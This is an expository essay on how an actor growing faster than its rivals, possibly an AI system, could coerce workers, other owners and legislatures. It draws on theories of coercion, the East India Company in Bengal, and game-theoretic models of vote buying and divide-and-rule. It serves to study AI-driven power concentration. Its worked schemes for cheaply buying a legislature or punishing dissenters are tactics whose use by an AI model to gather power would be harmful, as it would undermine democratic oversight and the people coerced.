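# How an actor that outgrows its rivals can coerce workers, owners of capital and representative institutions

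## When does having more than anyone else become power over them?

Economic power is the ability to bring things about with what one owns, earns or produces. Most people who have some use it for ordinary ends, such as hiring, building, buying and investing. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether one holder could gather so much that others must do as it wishes, without a coup or a conquest. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question because AI might let one holder grow much faster than the rest. That holder could be a state, which can tax and imprison; a firm, which works through property and contracts under laws that others can change; or an AI system that has come to control resources itself. It might dominate workers, who live by selling their labour; other owners of capital, from shopkeepers to pension funds; and representative institutions,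 such as parliaments and elected councils.

The argument that greater resources could become power over others has four steps. An actor first outgrows its rivals, meaning that it grows faster than they do until it holds more resources than all of them combined. Other people then come to depend on it for jobs, credit or equipment they cannot get elsewhere, or to fear that it could ruin them. The actor uses this dependence or fear to get a worker to accept a lower wage, an owner to sell a company or a legislature to drop a bill. The resulting cheaper labour, added assets or friendlier laws bring it more resources, and it grows faster still.

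The loop can break at any of these points. A very large seller may have customers who can shop elsewhere. A supplier that everyone depends on may want only to be paid. A firm may spend more to win a concession than the concession is worth. Showing that an actor has become very large therefore establishes only the first step. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a careers charity, describes a similar loop in which concentrated wealth makes it easier to gain political influence, and control over institutions makes it easier to amass wealth. The experts the charity consulted disagreed about which part of the loop matters most.

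### Getting things done and getting people to comply

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, describing power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". This covers both the power to get things done, such as damming a river in an empty valley, and power over people, such as making residents leave a valley so that it can be dammed. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction between the power to earn money and carry out projects and the power to make political decisions, and acknowledges that existing laws might prevent an actor with the first from gaining the second.

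In the past, the first kind of power usually required other people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Whoever directs a project that large has to pay or persuade many people who could refuse.

Whether a party can refuse a deal depends on its outside option, the economists' term for whatever it gets if it says no. When outside options are poor, the other side has market power, the ability of a seller or buyer to set terms because others have few alternatives. Market power is the most common way that resources become power over people, and it can exist on a very small scale. A related measure, the labour share, is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. 80,000 Hours expects automation to lower it by default. A low labour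 share would leave workers as a whole with less, but it would not by itself give anyone power over them, since the income could go to thousands of competing owners. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Coercion is one way of exercising power over people. It means getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be, rather than by offering them a gain. The entitlement clause is the awkward part of this definition, and it comes from an argument that the American philosopher Robert Nozick began in 1969.

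In Nozick's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets it out, one party coerces another out of an act by announcing that it will attach a consequence that makes the act less attractive than refraining. The first party must aim to prevent the act, and the second must believe the announcement and refrain, partly to make the consequence less likely. These conditions alone do not distinguish a robbery from a sale. A robber or a company selling a life-saving drug could say "Your money or your life", and in both cases the listener pays to avoid something worse. Nozick therefore compared the listener's position after refusing with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat puts someone who refuses below the baseline, while an offer leaves them at the baseline if they refuse and raises them above it if they accept.

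But "expected" has two senses. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a statistical baseline (what usually happens) from a moral one (what ought to happen). In Nozick's own example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline but plainly a threat by the moral one. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still scholars' usual starting point, kept only the moral baseline and added a second requirement, that the victim have no reasonable choice but to give in.

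Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, had attacked this view decades before Nozick wrote. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) considered a person without property who refuses to work for anyone. The person must eat, but the law forbids eating food that belongs to someone else. Growing food requires land and making goods to sell requires machinery, and other people own both. Each owner can set the terms for using their property, and the police enforce the owner's right to refuse. Hale concluded that property law itself coerces people into wage work.

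Hale thought workers could also put pressure on employers. They can withhold their labour, and they earn more than bare subsistence only because the employer is generous or fears they will leave. "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," he wrote. He did not mean to condemn an act by calling it coercive.

Hale also answered those who tie coercion to entitlements. If coercion means threatening to do what the law forbids, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, so asking whether a particular one does is uninformative. If it means threatening to do what morality forbids, the speaker must judge the act before applying the word. The usual reply is that Hale's own usage is far too broad. *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) gives the example of a person who declines to donate a kidney. By Hale's logic, this person coerces the patient who needs it, since the law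 protects the refusal just as it protects a factory owner's. Hale could accept the result because he attached no blame to the word, but he would then need another word for the cases that ought to worry people.

### The same wage in two towns

Suppose an employer says "accept this wage or leave" in a town with ten employers of similar size. A worker who refuses loses nothing they had a right to and can try the other nine. Under Nozick's test with the moral baseline, the employer has made an offer. Hale would call it weak coercion, because he held that an employer's threat to withhold wages is more effective the harder it is to find another job.

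If the other nine close, the employer may propose the same wage in the same words, but refusal now means destitution or leaving town. Only the worker's outside option has changed. That makes the pressure severe for Hale, but it doesn't affect Nozick's verdict. In a later book, Nozick argued that a worker who must choose between working and starving still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else has acted voluntarily and within their rights.

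Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) took a position between them by asking how the worker came to have no alternative. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island where all the jobs are bad, and offers him one of them the next day. A second factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, gets there first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman argued that both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him. He held that a wage offer is coercive when a better alternative is feasible and the party making the offer prevents the worker from having it. He drew the same distinction between a trader who corners the market in penicillin and one whose stock happens to be the last left after an accident.

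In the second town, then, whether the surviving firm coerces its workers depends on how it came to have no rivals. If the other nine firms failed in a recession, it may be exploiting its workers without coercing them. If it bought the nine and shut them, or got the council to refuse permits to newcomers, it looks much more like the kidnapper.

Other writers think dependence can be enough for coercion, whatever its origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan McGregor finds coercion in a market when the weaker party has no one else to deal with, the stronger party has influence over whether the weaker party suffers some serious harm, and the stronger party takes advantage of this. Even Friedrich Hayek, an economist famous for defending free markets, left room for a similar view. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* reports that he thought a supplier's terms could be coercive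 only if the service was crucial to the customer's existence or to what the customer most valued. This leaves open whether the sole employer in a poor and isolated town could coerce its workers.

Zimmerman's account of coercion seems the most useful for judging an actor that outgrows everyone else. Under Hale's, every wage is coercive, so replacing ten employers with one introduces nothing new. Nozick's would exclude how an actor removes other people's alternatives, as long as each purchase was lawful. It is also weak when the actor targets legislatures. If current law determines people's entitlements, an actor with enough influence over the law can lower the baseline for judging proposals, so that what used to be a threat counts as an offer. The relevant entitlements therefore have to rest on something besides current law, and people will disagree about what.

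Zimmerman's account also has a weakness, which he acknowledged. Workers and local supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owners were closing. A study had found the business viable, but nobody would lend them the money. Zimmerman left open whether the holders of capital had prevented an alternative or merely declined to help with one. The question becomes pressing if a single actor holds most of the capital, because its refusal to lend would then have nearly the same effect as a ban.

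### How large is large?

According to 80,000 Hours, the largest national economy accounts for about a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for as much as 1%. Both are therefore far from outgrowing the rest of the world combined. A country with a quarter of world output would have to triple its economy while all the others stood still just to match them combined. (In a fictional scenario that the charity uses as an illustration, the American economy does this by 2035.) A company at 1% would have to grow about a hundredfold.

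An actor may need only a small share of world output to dominate a particular group of people. The sole employer in a small town has outgrown every rival that matters to the workers there, even if its share of world output is negligible. Suppliers of essential goods can hold similar power. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and they warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to the governments and industries that rely on it.

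Private fortunes are smaller still. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was worth about 1.5% of American GDP at his peak, according to The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026), and Elon Musk may be even richer, depending on how one counts. That percentage compares total wealth with one year's output. If Rockefeller could have sold everything at its full value, the proceeds would have bought less than six days of the country's output.

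The Economist compared the power of tycoons by looking at more than their wealth. It took eleven waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, and picked the five people most responsible for controlling and spreading each. It scored them on their personal wealth, on the revenue, employment and market value of their companies at their peak, and on its subjective judgement of how firmly they controlled those companies. It scaled the figures to the GDP or population of the day. Data on the earlier tycoons were poor, and the newspaper calls the result only its best estimate.

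Henry Ford ranked first. His fortune, at well over 1% of GDP, was smaller than Rockefeller's, but his company employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925, and his family owned all of it after he bought out the minority shareholders in 1919. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth, Musk eighth, mostly for cars and rockets, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh, mostly for social media. The three men whose power rests most directly on AI all ranked in the bottom half: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work. Their laboratories have few employees, and none of them controls his company as Ford did. Altman's board briefly removed him in 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has superiors at Google.

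The ranking shows why wealth alone is a poor measure of power. It does not measure how many people depend on the holder, whether anyone can overrule them, or what the state will tolerate. Rockefeller's fortune did not stop the Supreme Court from ordering the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, whereas the banker J. P. Morgan had so much influence over the financial system that he in effect acted as the country's central bank in the panic of 1907.

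The Economist's index can misjudge the power of AI companies because it counts employees as a source of power and leaves out users. Counting employees was reasonable for Ford, whose workers needed his wages. But employees can also strike, quit or refuse an order, so a company that could do without them would score lower on the index while facing fewer people able to resist it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users when the newspaper drew up its ranking, and how much power they give OpenAI depends on how easily they could switch to an alternative.

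## Has one company ever dominated workers, other owners and a government at once?

The tycoons in The Economist's ranking all lived under governments much stronger than they were. So did the directors of the English East India Company in London, but in Bengal, in north-east India, their company became the government. The company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal licence to trade. By 1833, according to Bowen's *The Business of Empire*, it controlled territory with 93.7 million people, who paid it £22.7 million a year in tax.

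In Bengal the Company came to dominate weavers, merchants and the local rulers. It never dominated the British Parliament, although for more than a century it was good at getting what it wanted there. It used very different methods in Bengal and in Parliament.

### Paying for a monopoly

Elizabeth I's charter gave the Company a monopoly of English trade with everything between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, which took in most of Asia. The monopoly was legally weak because the monarch could cancel the charter with two years' notice. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) traces what the Company paid to keep it. James I and Charles I both licensed rival traders. In 1641 Charles I also took the Company's stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the Crown repaid only about half. The Company's later loans were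 more like payments for its privileges. It lent heavily to Charles II during and after his Dutch wars, and he confirmed those privileges in 1676. The Company then gave him 10,000 guineas and promised a similar gift every New Year's Day. Its shares rose from around £80 in 1672 to £365 in 1681.

Parliament mattered more after the revolution of 1688, and both the Company and its enemies spent money to influence it. In 1690 a syndicate under Thomas Papillon, a former director, raised £180,000 for this purpose. In 1695 the House of Commons investigated allegations that the Company had spent more than £200,000 on the king and members of Parliament. Two years later King William needed money for a war with France. The Company offered him £500,000 at 4% interest. A rival syndicate with friends in the Whig party, which then had a majority, offered £2 million at 8%, and Parliament gave the rival the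 exclusive right to the trade. The old Company recovered its position only by merging with the new one. Just before the merger took effect in 1709, Queen Anne's government demanded an interest-free loan of £1.2 million.

The Company was far from dominating the government. It was buying its privileges from people who could sell them to rivals instead, and in the 1690s its rivals had more money and better connections. Its position became safer over the following decades, largely because party conflict died down and the government found other ways to borrow. In 1744 the Company lent the government another £1 million at 3% and got its monopoly extended until at least 1780. Bogart notes that from then on the government waited for each charter to expire before changing the terms.

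### Taxes instead of silver

Until the 1750s the Company bought Indian cloth largely with silver, because British manufactures did not sell easily in Asia. It had small trading posts at Bombay, Calcutta and Madras, and soldiers to protect them. Its monopoly helped to pay for the soldiers, who also helped to justify the monopoly because the Crown valued the Company partly for defending English trade in Asia against other Europeans. The Company's forces grew when war with France spread to India in the 1740s.

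In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured Calcutta. The next year Robert Clive, a Company official turned soldier, defeated him at Plassey, and the Company installed a new nawab. The Company won another victory in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Bengal's nominal overlord, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Bowen gives contemporary estimates of the yield, which range from £2 million to £4 million a year. The British government's own revenue was about £11.2 million in 1770, so the Company had acquired an income roughly a fifth to a third as large.

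The Company collected taxes in rupees in Bengal, but its shareholders wanted dividends in London. One way to move the money was to spend the rupees on cloth and silk and sell the goods in London. The Company no longer had to send out silver to pay for everything it bought, and Bengal's taxpayers were in effect paying for the goods it carried away. This also made the Company's legal monopoly more useful. As late as 1792 Henry Dundas, the minister negotiating a new charter, defended the monopoly on imports as the best way to bring India's surplus revenue to England. Tax revenue also paid for a larger army, which helped collect the taxes and conquered more land to tax.

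The directors had not planned any of this. Their secretary told the Commons in 1767, "We don't want conquest and power", and Bowen describes them as consistently opposed to taking more territory. But they were months away by ship from the men who commanded the army, and those men could make fortunes by using it.

### Weavers with one buyer

Merchants in Bengal had long paid weavers part of the price of their cloth in advance. A weaver used the money to buy yarn and to live on while working, and the merchant had first claim on the cloth. Prakash (2009) points out that these debts already gave merchants some power to coerce weavers. But weavers could choose among many buyers, including Dutch, French, English and Indian ones. In 1700 Dutch agents in Bengal complained that "the weavers can no longer be coerced", because anyone who offered poor terms lost the cloth to a competitor.

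After Plassey the Company kept giving weavers advances but took away their choice of buyer. Much of the evidence comes from Johannes Ross, who toured the weaving districts in 1767 for the Dutch East India Company. Ross had a motive to exaggerate, since the English were taking cloth his employer wanted, but his report gives names, dates, prices and counts of looms. In the district of Haripal, the English had just forced advances on the best weavers for all the cloth each could expect to make in a year, which left them no time to work for anyone else. John Bitter, the Company's representative, ordered the arrest of six weavers who had been protesting about low prices. Three days later the English ordered all weavers to work only for them for the next three months, under threat of severe punishment. At the village of Khattorah, weavers who had accepted French orders had been beaten and fined,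 and their cloth had been cut from the looms.

The Company paid weavers an average of 12 rupees for a piece of cotton that would have fetched 16 from the Dutch. Weavers claimed they lost a rupee or two on the yarn alone. A delegation took a petition to Calcutta and came back with an order in their favour, but Bitter ignored it and threatened to arrest them if they continued. In eight days that July, 26 weavers abandoned their looms.

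The Company also held a monopsony, or market power as a buyer, over raw silk in three districts. It bought silk from farmers and sold it to weavers at about twice the price. In March 1769, the directors wrote that Bengal's silk workers were to wind silk in the Company's factories and work nowhere else (Bhattacharya 2024, *Yesterdate*). They wanted to help silk manufacturers in Britain.

The Company's conduct was clearly coercive by Zimmerman's test, under which an offer is coercive if the party making it also removed the better alternatives. The role of the Company's wealth is harder to judge, but Ross's prices suggest it was small. The Company bought the most cloth but paid the least for it. Where it paid 10 rupees for a piece, the Dutch paid a little over 12, and private English traders under the Company's protection would pay as much as 14.

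The Company used the same kind of contracts in Gujarat, in western India, but got much less obedience from weavers there than in Bengal. Lakshmi Subramanian, in a chapter published alongside Prakash's, shows that the Company shared political power in Gujarat until the start of the nineteenth century, and that weavers kept much more of their independence. In 1800 merchants who supplied the Company in the port of Surat complained that a broker's men were offering weavers higher prices and carrying off the cloth. Political control was not the only difference between the two regions, since Gujarat's weavers lived mainly in towns and could move quickly.

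Ross counted 5,582 weavers in two districts with enough looms for nearly 13,000, and he blamed the shortage partly on English violence and partly on recruitment for the Company's army. Prakash nevertheless concludes that the long-term damage to output was small, because Bengal's textile trade went on growing. But the Company and private English traders took a larger share of the money, leaving weavers and merchants with a smaller one. British factory-made cloth did not do its full damage to Indian weavers until the following century.

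### From partners to subordinates

Indian merchants and bankers had helped the Company into power. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading banking family, backed the plot that brought down the nawab in 1757. Merchants known as *paikars* handled much of the Company's buying, and some of those who dealt with Europeans were rich and owned ships. In 1709 a group of suppliers refused new contracts with the Dutch company until it agreed to stop cutting prices over small differences in quality.

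The Company's men soon claimed exemption from Bengal's inland customs duties even when trading for themselves, a privilege Indian merchants did not have. In 1763 a later nawab, Mir Qasim, responded by abolishing the duties for everyone, which would have put Indian merchants on equal terms. The Company's council in Calcutta rejected this, went to war with him and restored his predecessor.

By 1767 even wealthy merchants could not safely refuse an order. Bitter detained the 41 paikars who supplied the Company around the town of Khirpai and told them to sign for 31,429 pieces of cloth. They had already told him that the area made only about 42,500 a year for all buyers. Those who refused received ten strokes of the cane and went to jail. They signed after a few days.

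The paikars were victims themselves, but they treated the weavers just as harshly. They could also make some of their money back. Bitter rejected 896 pieces that year as substandard and returned them to the paikars, who paid him three rupees per piece and his chief agent half a rupee. The paikars could sell many of these on the open market and still clear about three rupees on each. The Company's power over its suppliers therefore enriched its own employee as well as its shareholders, and the suppliers had a small financial incentive to keep quiet about the payments.

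The town of Khirpai stood on land assigned to the Jagat Seths, the richest banking house in Bengal. When weavers began to flee, the family's local administrator asked the head of the house to intervene. He replied, ten years after Plassey, that he could do nothing.

### What the Company could get in London

Many people in Britain came to depend on the Company's money, although it could not cane anyone there into signing a contract. Times Higher Education's *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown*, a review of Bowen's book, lists stockholders, bondholders, sailors and shipbuilders, along with the makers of copper, small arms and woollens for export to India. Bogart reports that 57 MPs represented the Company's interests in 1784 and 101 in 1805, or 10% and 15% of the House of Commons. In 1790 these MPs were divided, with 35 siding with William Pitt's government and 25 with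 the opposition, but Bogart thinks that losing those 35 could have seriously affected Pitt's ability to govern.

The Company did best against the government in the early 1780s. Lord North, the prime minister, wanted a loan of £2 million in return for renewing the charter. He lowered the demand to £1.4 million, threatened to end the charter, and then settled for a share of higher dividends and a payment of £400,000, which the Company never paid in full. In 1783 Charles James Fox, by then a leading minister, introduced a bill to increase state control over the Company. Directors and shareholders joined the king to defeat it in the House of Lords, and its defeat helped bring down the government.

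The Company had less power over the legislature than these episodes suggest. It needed the king's help to stop Fox, and it could resist North only because the government needed it. Britain was fighting France, and the Company was paying for the army that defended India. When the Company had less to offer, ministers treated it harshly. In 1767, two years after it acquired Bengal's taxes, they made it pay the Treasury £400,000 a year.

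### Ninety-three years to remove it

Parliament took power away from the Company in stages. The table counts the years from the grant of Bengal's taxes in 1765.

| Step | Years after 1765 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | 8 | Created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta; directors had to show ministers their correspondence on Indian government |
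| Pitt's India Act, 1784 | 19 | A government Board of Control could direct the Company's political, military and tax affairs |
| Charter Act, 1813 | 48 | Ended the monopoly of trade with India |
| Charter Act, 1833 | 68 | Ended the monopoly of trade with China, and with it the Company's life as a trader |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | 93 | Transferred the Company's territories and powers to the Crown |

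The first step was possible because the Company had run out of money. War in India and the annual payment to the Treasury were expensive. A famine in 1769 and 1770 had killed at least a million people in Bengal, and perhaps many more. Then a banking panic in 1772 made it hard to borrow. The Bank of England had already helped the Company by that December, when the directors faced a parliamentary committee over allegations of embezzlement and bribe-taking (Sattin, 2019, *William Dalrymple has nailed the East India Company for what it was*). In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million and Parliament passed the Regulating Act. The Company repaid the loan by 1777, but the new controls remained.

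Even then, Parliament was slow to master Indian affairs. Bowen (2009) observes in *The policy-makers* that they had hardly come up at Westminster before the 1760s, and most politicians were ill-equipped to deal with them. Pitt succeeded in 1784 where Fox had failed, partly because he let the directors keep their trade and their right to appoint people to jobs in India.

The loss of the Indian monopoly in 1813 had different causes. Manufacturers in the north of England wanted to export to India, and their part of the economy had grown too large for ministers to ignore easily. Parliament received 130 petitions to open the trade. Officials had also become more sympathetic to free trade, and the government had less to lose. The Company's goods other than tea came mostly from India, and by 1810 customs duties on them supplied only 0.2% of government revenue. Duties on tea, which came from China,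 supplied 4.5%, and the China monopoly lasted another twenty years.

Luck also played a part. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, whose government the Company knew well. An election followed, and the share of the Company's MPs who supported the government fell from 57% to 28%. One director later admitted, "I had no idea we stood on such weak ground." Bogart treats the assassination as one of several causes. That seems right, because the manufacturers would still have been there at the next renewal.

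By 1858 the Company was administering India under the supervision of ministers. The Crown took over that year, after a rebellion that had begun in 1857 among the Company's Indian soldiers.

These reforms came late for the weavers and did little to help them. In 1775 the Company's government in Calcutta announced that weavers were free to deal with anyone they liked, but the Dutch were still complaining about English interference. Reports of misrule turned opinion in Britain against the Company, but the people it ruled had no votes in the Parliament that was regulating it. Indians gained very little control over the Company or the ministers who now controlled it. Most of the Company's conquests came after Pitt's act.

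### With and without an army

The case applies only partly to a company, or any other actor, that has nothing but wealth, because the Company's position in Bengal rested on force. The Company needed soldiers to replace a nawab and win the right to collect taxes, and Bitter's contracts depended on caning and jailing. The advances were ordinary credit, and until 1757 they had left weavers free enough to bargain. The Company needed only money to make loans and gifts to kings and to win the goodwill of MPs. It also paid for its trading monopoly, but relied on the state to enforce it by law against other English merchants.

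The Company is also a poor example of the loop in which resources bring power and power brings more resources, because it needed a rescue within eight years of gaining Bengal's taxes. Armies used up much of the gain, the Treasury took a share, and employees like Bitter took some for themselves. The Company also never outgrew the British state, which had a larger income and could rewrite its charter. A company facing a weaker or poorer government might have lasted longer, and the nawabs of Bengal are an example of how such a government could fare.

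Dalrymple (2015), in *The East India Company*, accepts that the Company has no exact modern equivalent, since neither Facebook nor Shell has regiments of infantry. He argues that the most powerful corporations do not need them, because they can rely on governments to protect their interests. There is some support for this argument. Standard Oil absorbed most of its American rivals without an army, and United Fruit, an American banana company, could often count on friendly governments in Central America. But a company that relies on a government's force has to keep that government's support. The East India Company spent two centuries trying to do so in London, but it lost its monopoly to a rival in 1697 and to northern manufacturers in 1813.

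## Why can one rich actor coerce many people who are stronger together?

John Bitter, the East India Company's man in Bengal, could have a merchant caned, but an actor with only money needs another way to coerce people. Those people are often stronger together than it is. A firm's workers could shut it down, and a legislature could tax away its profits. The actor's advantage, whatever its size, is that it can decide alone, while the others have to agree on a plan and trust one another to stick to it. Economists and game theorists have worked out several ways to exploit this.

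### What each side gets if talks fail

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to two-sided bargaining that economists still use as a default. In its simplest form, each side gets its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal, plus half the surplus, which is what the deal adds to the two outside options combined. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2006), a survey of economists' work on fighting and threats, notes that several models of bargaining by alternating offers lead to the same split.

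Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. The worker could earn 20 elsewhere, and the firm would make nothing without her. The deal adds 80, and if they split that equally, her wage is 20 plus 40, or 60. If the firm can replace her and still make 70, the deal adds only 10, and her wage falls to 25. If the firm can also make sure that nobody else hires her, she would earn nothing elsewhere, so the deal adds 30 and her wage falls to 15, even though she and the firm still produce 100 together.

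Only the last change, in which the firm takes away her alternative, is coercive by Zimmerman's test. Such a blacklist is worth 10 per worker to the firm. If it costs 1,000 to organise, a firm with 50 workers would lose 500, while a firm with 5,000 workers would gain 49,000. Being large can therefore make coercion profitable even when it gives the firm no more power over any one worker.

The workers' best reply is to bargain as a group. A firm that can easily replace one worker may be unable to replace them all at once. If it would make nothing without them, its outside option is 0 again and the wage returns to 60, or to 50 if the blacklist holds. Either way, each worker gains 35 by acting with the others.

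Some laboratory evidence suggests that people use this kind of advantage when they have it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had small groups play a repeated game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. One randomly chosen member could replace one of the others every ten rounds. Almost half of the people given this power extorted the others, getting them to cooperate while cooperating less themselves. They earned substantially more than those who had the same power but did not extort.

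### Buying a majority without paying for it

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that bribing a whole committee can cost much less than bribing one official. In its example, a developer wants to build on a green area owned by three neighbours, all of whom would hate the result. The developer can get their consent for almost nothing by offering each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is pivotal.

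The scheme works in larger bodies too. Suppose that each of 101 legislators would lose $1 million if a bill passed, and that 51 votes would pass it. A buyer promises every member $1.1 million for a yes vote that proves pivotal and $1,000 for any other yes vote. A member who thinks it through has two cases to consider:

- If exactly 50 of the others vote yes, the member's vote decides. Voting no leaves the member at zero. Voting yes costs $1 million and brings in $1.1 million, for a gain of $100,000.
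- If any other number vote yes, the bill will pass or fail whatever the member does, and voting yes brings in $1,000.

Each member does better by voting yes in both cases, so the bill passes 101 to 0. Nobody's vote was pivotal, so the buyer pays $101,000 in total, and the members lose $101 million between them. The bill might be worth only $150,000 to the buyer.

Talking it over beforehand would not protect the members. They could all pledge to vote no, but each would still be $1,000 better off for breaking the pledge. No member can stop the bill or the loss alone, so each sells a vote that makes no difference to the outcome.

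The price depends heavily on the voting rules, as this table for the same bill shows.

| How the decision is made | What the buyer must spend |
|---|---|
| 101 members, majority rule, public votes | $101,000 |
| One official with the same $1 million at stake | Just over $1 million |
| 101 members, majority rule, secret votes | Just over $51 million |
| 101 members, unanimity, public votes | Just over $101 million |

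A secret ballot multiplies the price by about 500 because the buyer can no longer tell who voted yes or whose vote was pivotal. The buyer can only promise money on the condition that the bill passes, and must fully compensate 51 people to be confident that it will. Unanimity raises the price further because every yes vote is pivotal, but it also lets any one member block a bill that the other 100 want.

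Members can make their votes more expensive to buy by signing a binding agreement before any buyer appears. For example, they could agree that anyone who votes yes on such a bill pays $2 million to those who vote no. The buyer would then have to cover the fine as well, and the members can set it as high as they like. But such a contract requires wealth and reliable enforcement, which legislators seldom have. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties are a substitute, since they make deals between politicians believable.

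He also considers a house rule that lets members switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. If all 101 must agree to the switch, the buyer can block it by buying off one member for about $1 million. If any member can demand the switch, the buyer must pay the full $101 million, but each member then effectively has a veto.

Secret voting has a drawback in a legislature, because constituents cannot punish a member whose vote they cannot see. Suppose a public yes vote would cost each member the equivalent of $200,000 in lost chances of re-election. The buyer would have to compensate all 101 for that loss, which raises the price from $101,000 to about $20 million. Under secrecy the price would be even higher, about $61 million, if angry constituents threw out everyone after the bill passed. Public votes stop being cheaper to buy only when the electoral penalty is slightly larger than the loss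 from the bill itself. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless constituents are well informed and put strong pressure on their representatives. This supports secret ballots in general elections, where voters answer to nobody, and may justify public votes in legislatures, where openness also lets constituents remove corrupt members.

A competing buyer can prevent the near-free purchase, although Dal Bó finds that it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. The purchase also requires members who are willing to take the money and who believe a rather complicated promise. Real bribes are probably simpler, but they can exploit the same weakness. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* studies a buyer who bribes more members than it needs, which makes each of them less likely to be decisive and so willing to accept a smaller bribe. Testimony about Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader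 convicted of jury tampering in 1964, suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the others.

The buyer's wealth matters more than the final payment suggests. If exactly 51 of the 101 legislators had voted yes, all 51 would have been pivotal and the buyer would have owed $56.1 million. Unless the legislation itself was worth that much, the buyer needed a fortune, not just $101,000, to make the offer believable.

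### Making an example of whoever moves first

A buyer of votes rewards people for going along, while a ruler who wants to stay in power can combine rewards with punishment. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) model this strategy in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* to explain why citizens put up with a ruler who plunders the whole country when they could depose him by cooperating.

Suppose that farmers and herders each produce 100 a year and the ruler takes 40 from each. The two groups can remove him only by acting together. One year the farmers call for a revolt. The ruler seizes everything they have produced, exempts the herders from that year's tax and offers them 85 of the farmers' 100 if they stay loyal.

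If the herders look two years ahead, loyalty brings them 185 now and 60 in each of the next two years, or 305 in all. Joining the revolt brings 100 a year, or 300. So they stay loyal, and the farmers have nothing to live on that year. The farmers can foresee this, so they never call for a revolt. The herders could expect the same treatment, so they don't call for one either. The ruler goes on collecting 80 a year and never has to carry out the threat or pay the reward.

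The scheme is harder to sustain against more patient people. If the herders looked four years ahead, they would want more than 160 to give up a future without the ruler. The farmers' output would cover only 100 of that, so the ruler would need to find the rest elsewhere. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore expect plunder to be more likely where foreign aid or natural resources give the ruler money to buy off opponents, and where the opposition is short-sighted. They also stress weak institutions, because a ruler who must tax everyone by the same law cannot confiscate one group's output to pay another.

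Bitter's arrest of the protesting weavers was the first half of this method. A firm without police powers has a milder option if its suppliers have few other customers. It can take orders away from the first supplier to complain to a regulator and give them to those that kept quiet.

Favours can also concentrate power without any punishment. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment on patronage, the trading of favours for support, in which groups of six competed repeatedly for prizes called chickens. When patronage was possible, the top player won almost half of the chickens on average and the bottom player won 2%. When it was not, the shares were 20% and 13%, and winning a chicken made a player less likely to win the next. Inequality under patronage was still milder than the experimenters had predicted from their theory, which is a reason not to take the neat results of these models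 too literally.

### When the other side fights back

People do sometimes resist, and then both sides spend money on winning. Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, which turns each side's spending into its chance of victory. If one side spends x and the other y, the first side's chance in the most common version is

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where m measures how decisive a lead in spending is. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies such functions to wars, strikes, lawsuits and election campaigns. With m at 1, a side that outspends its opponent by two to one wins 67% of the time. With m at 3 it wins 89% of the time, and as m grows without limit the bigger spender becomes certain to win. Nobody knows the right value for most real struggles. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions when they wrote their survey.

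Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones, rather than falling further behind as one might expect, because they have good reason to fight harder. A poor side adds little to the total by putting its resources into production, but by fighting it can win a share of everything the rich side makes.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, two equally productive sides each divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over the combined output. If one side has 120, the other has 80, and m is 1, each does best by devoting 50 to the fight, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. Together they produce 100, and each can expect half of it, even though the richer side began with 60% of the resources. Both would have been better off if neither had armed.

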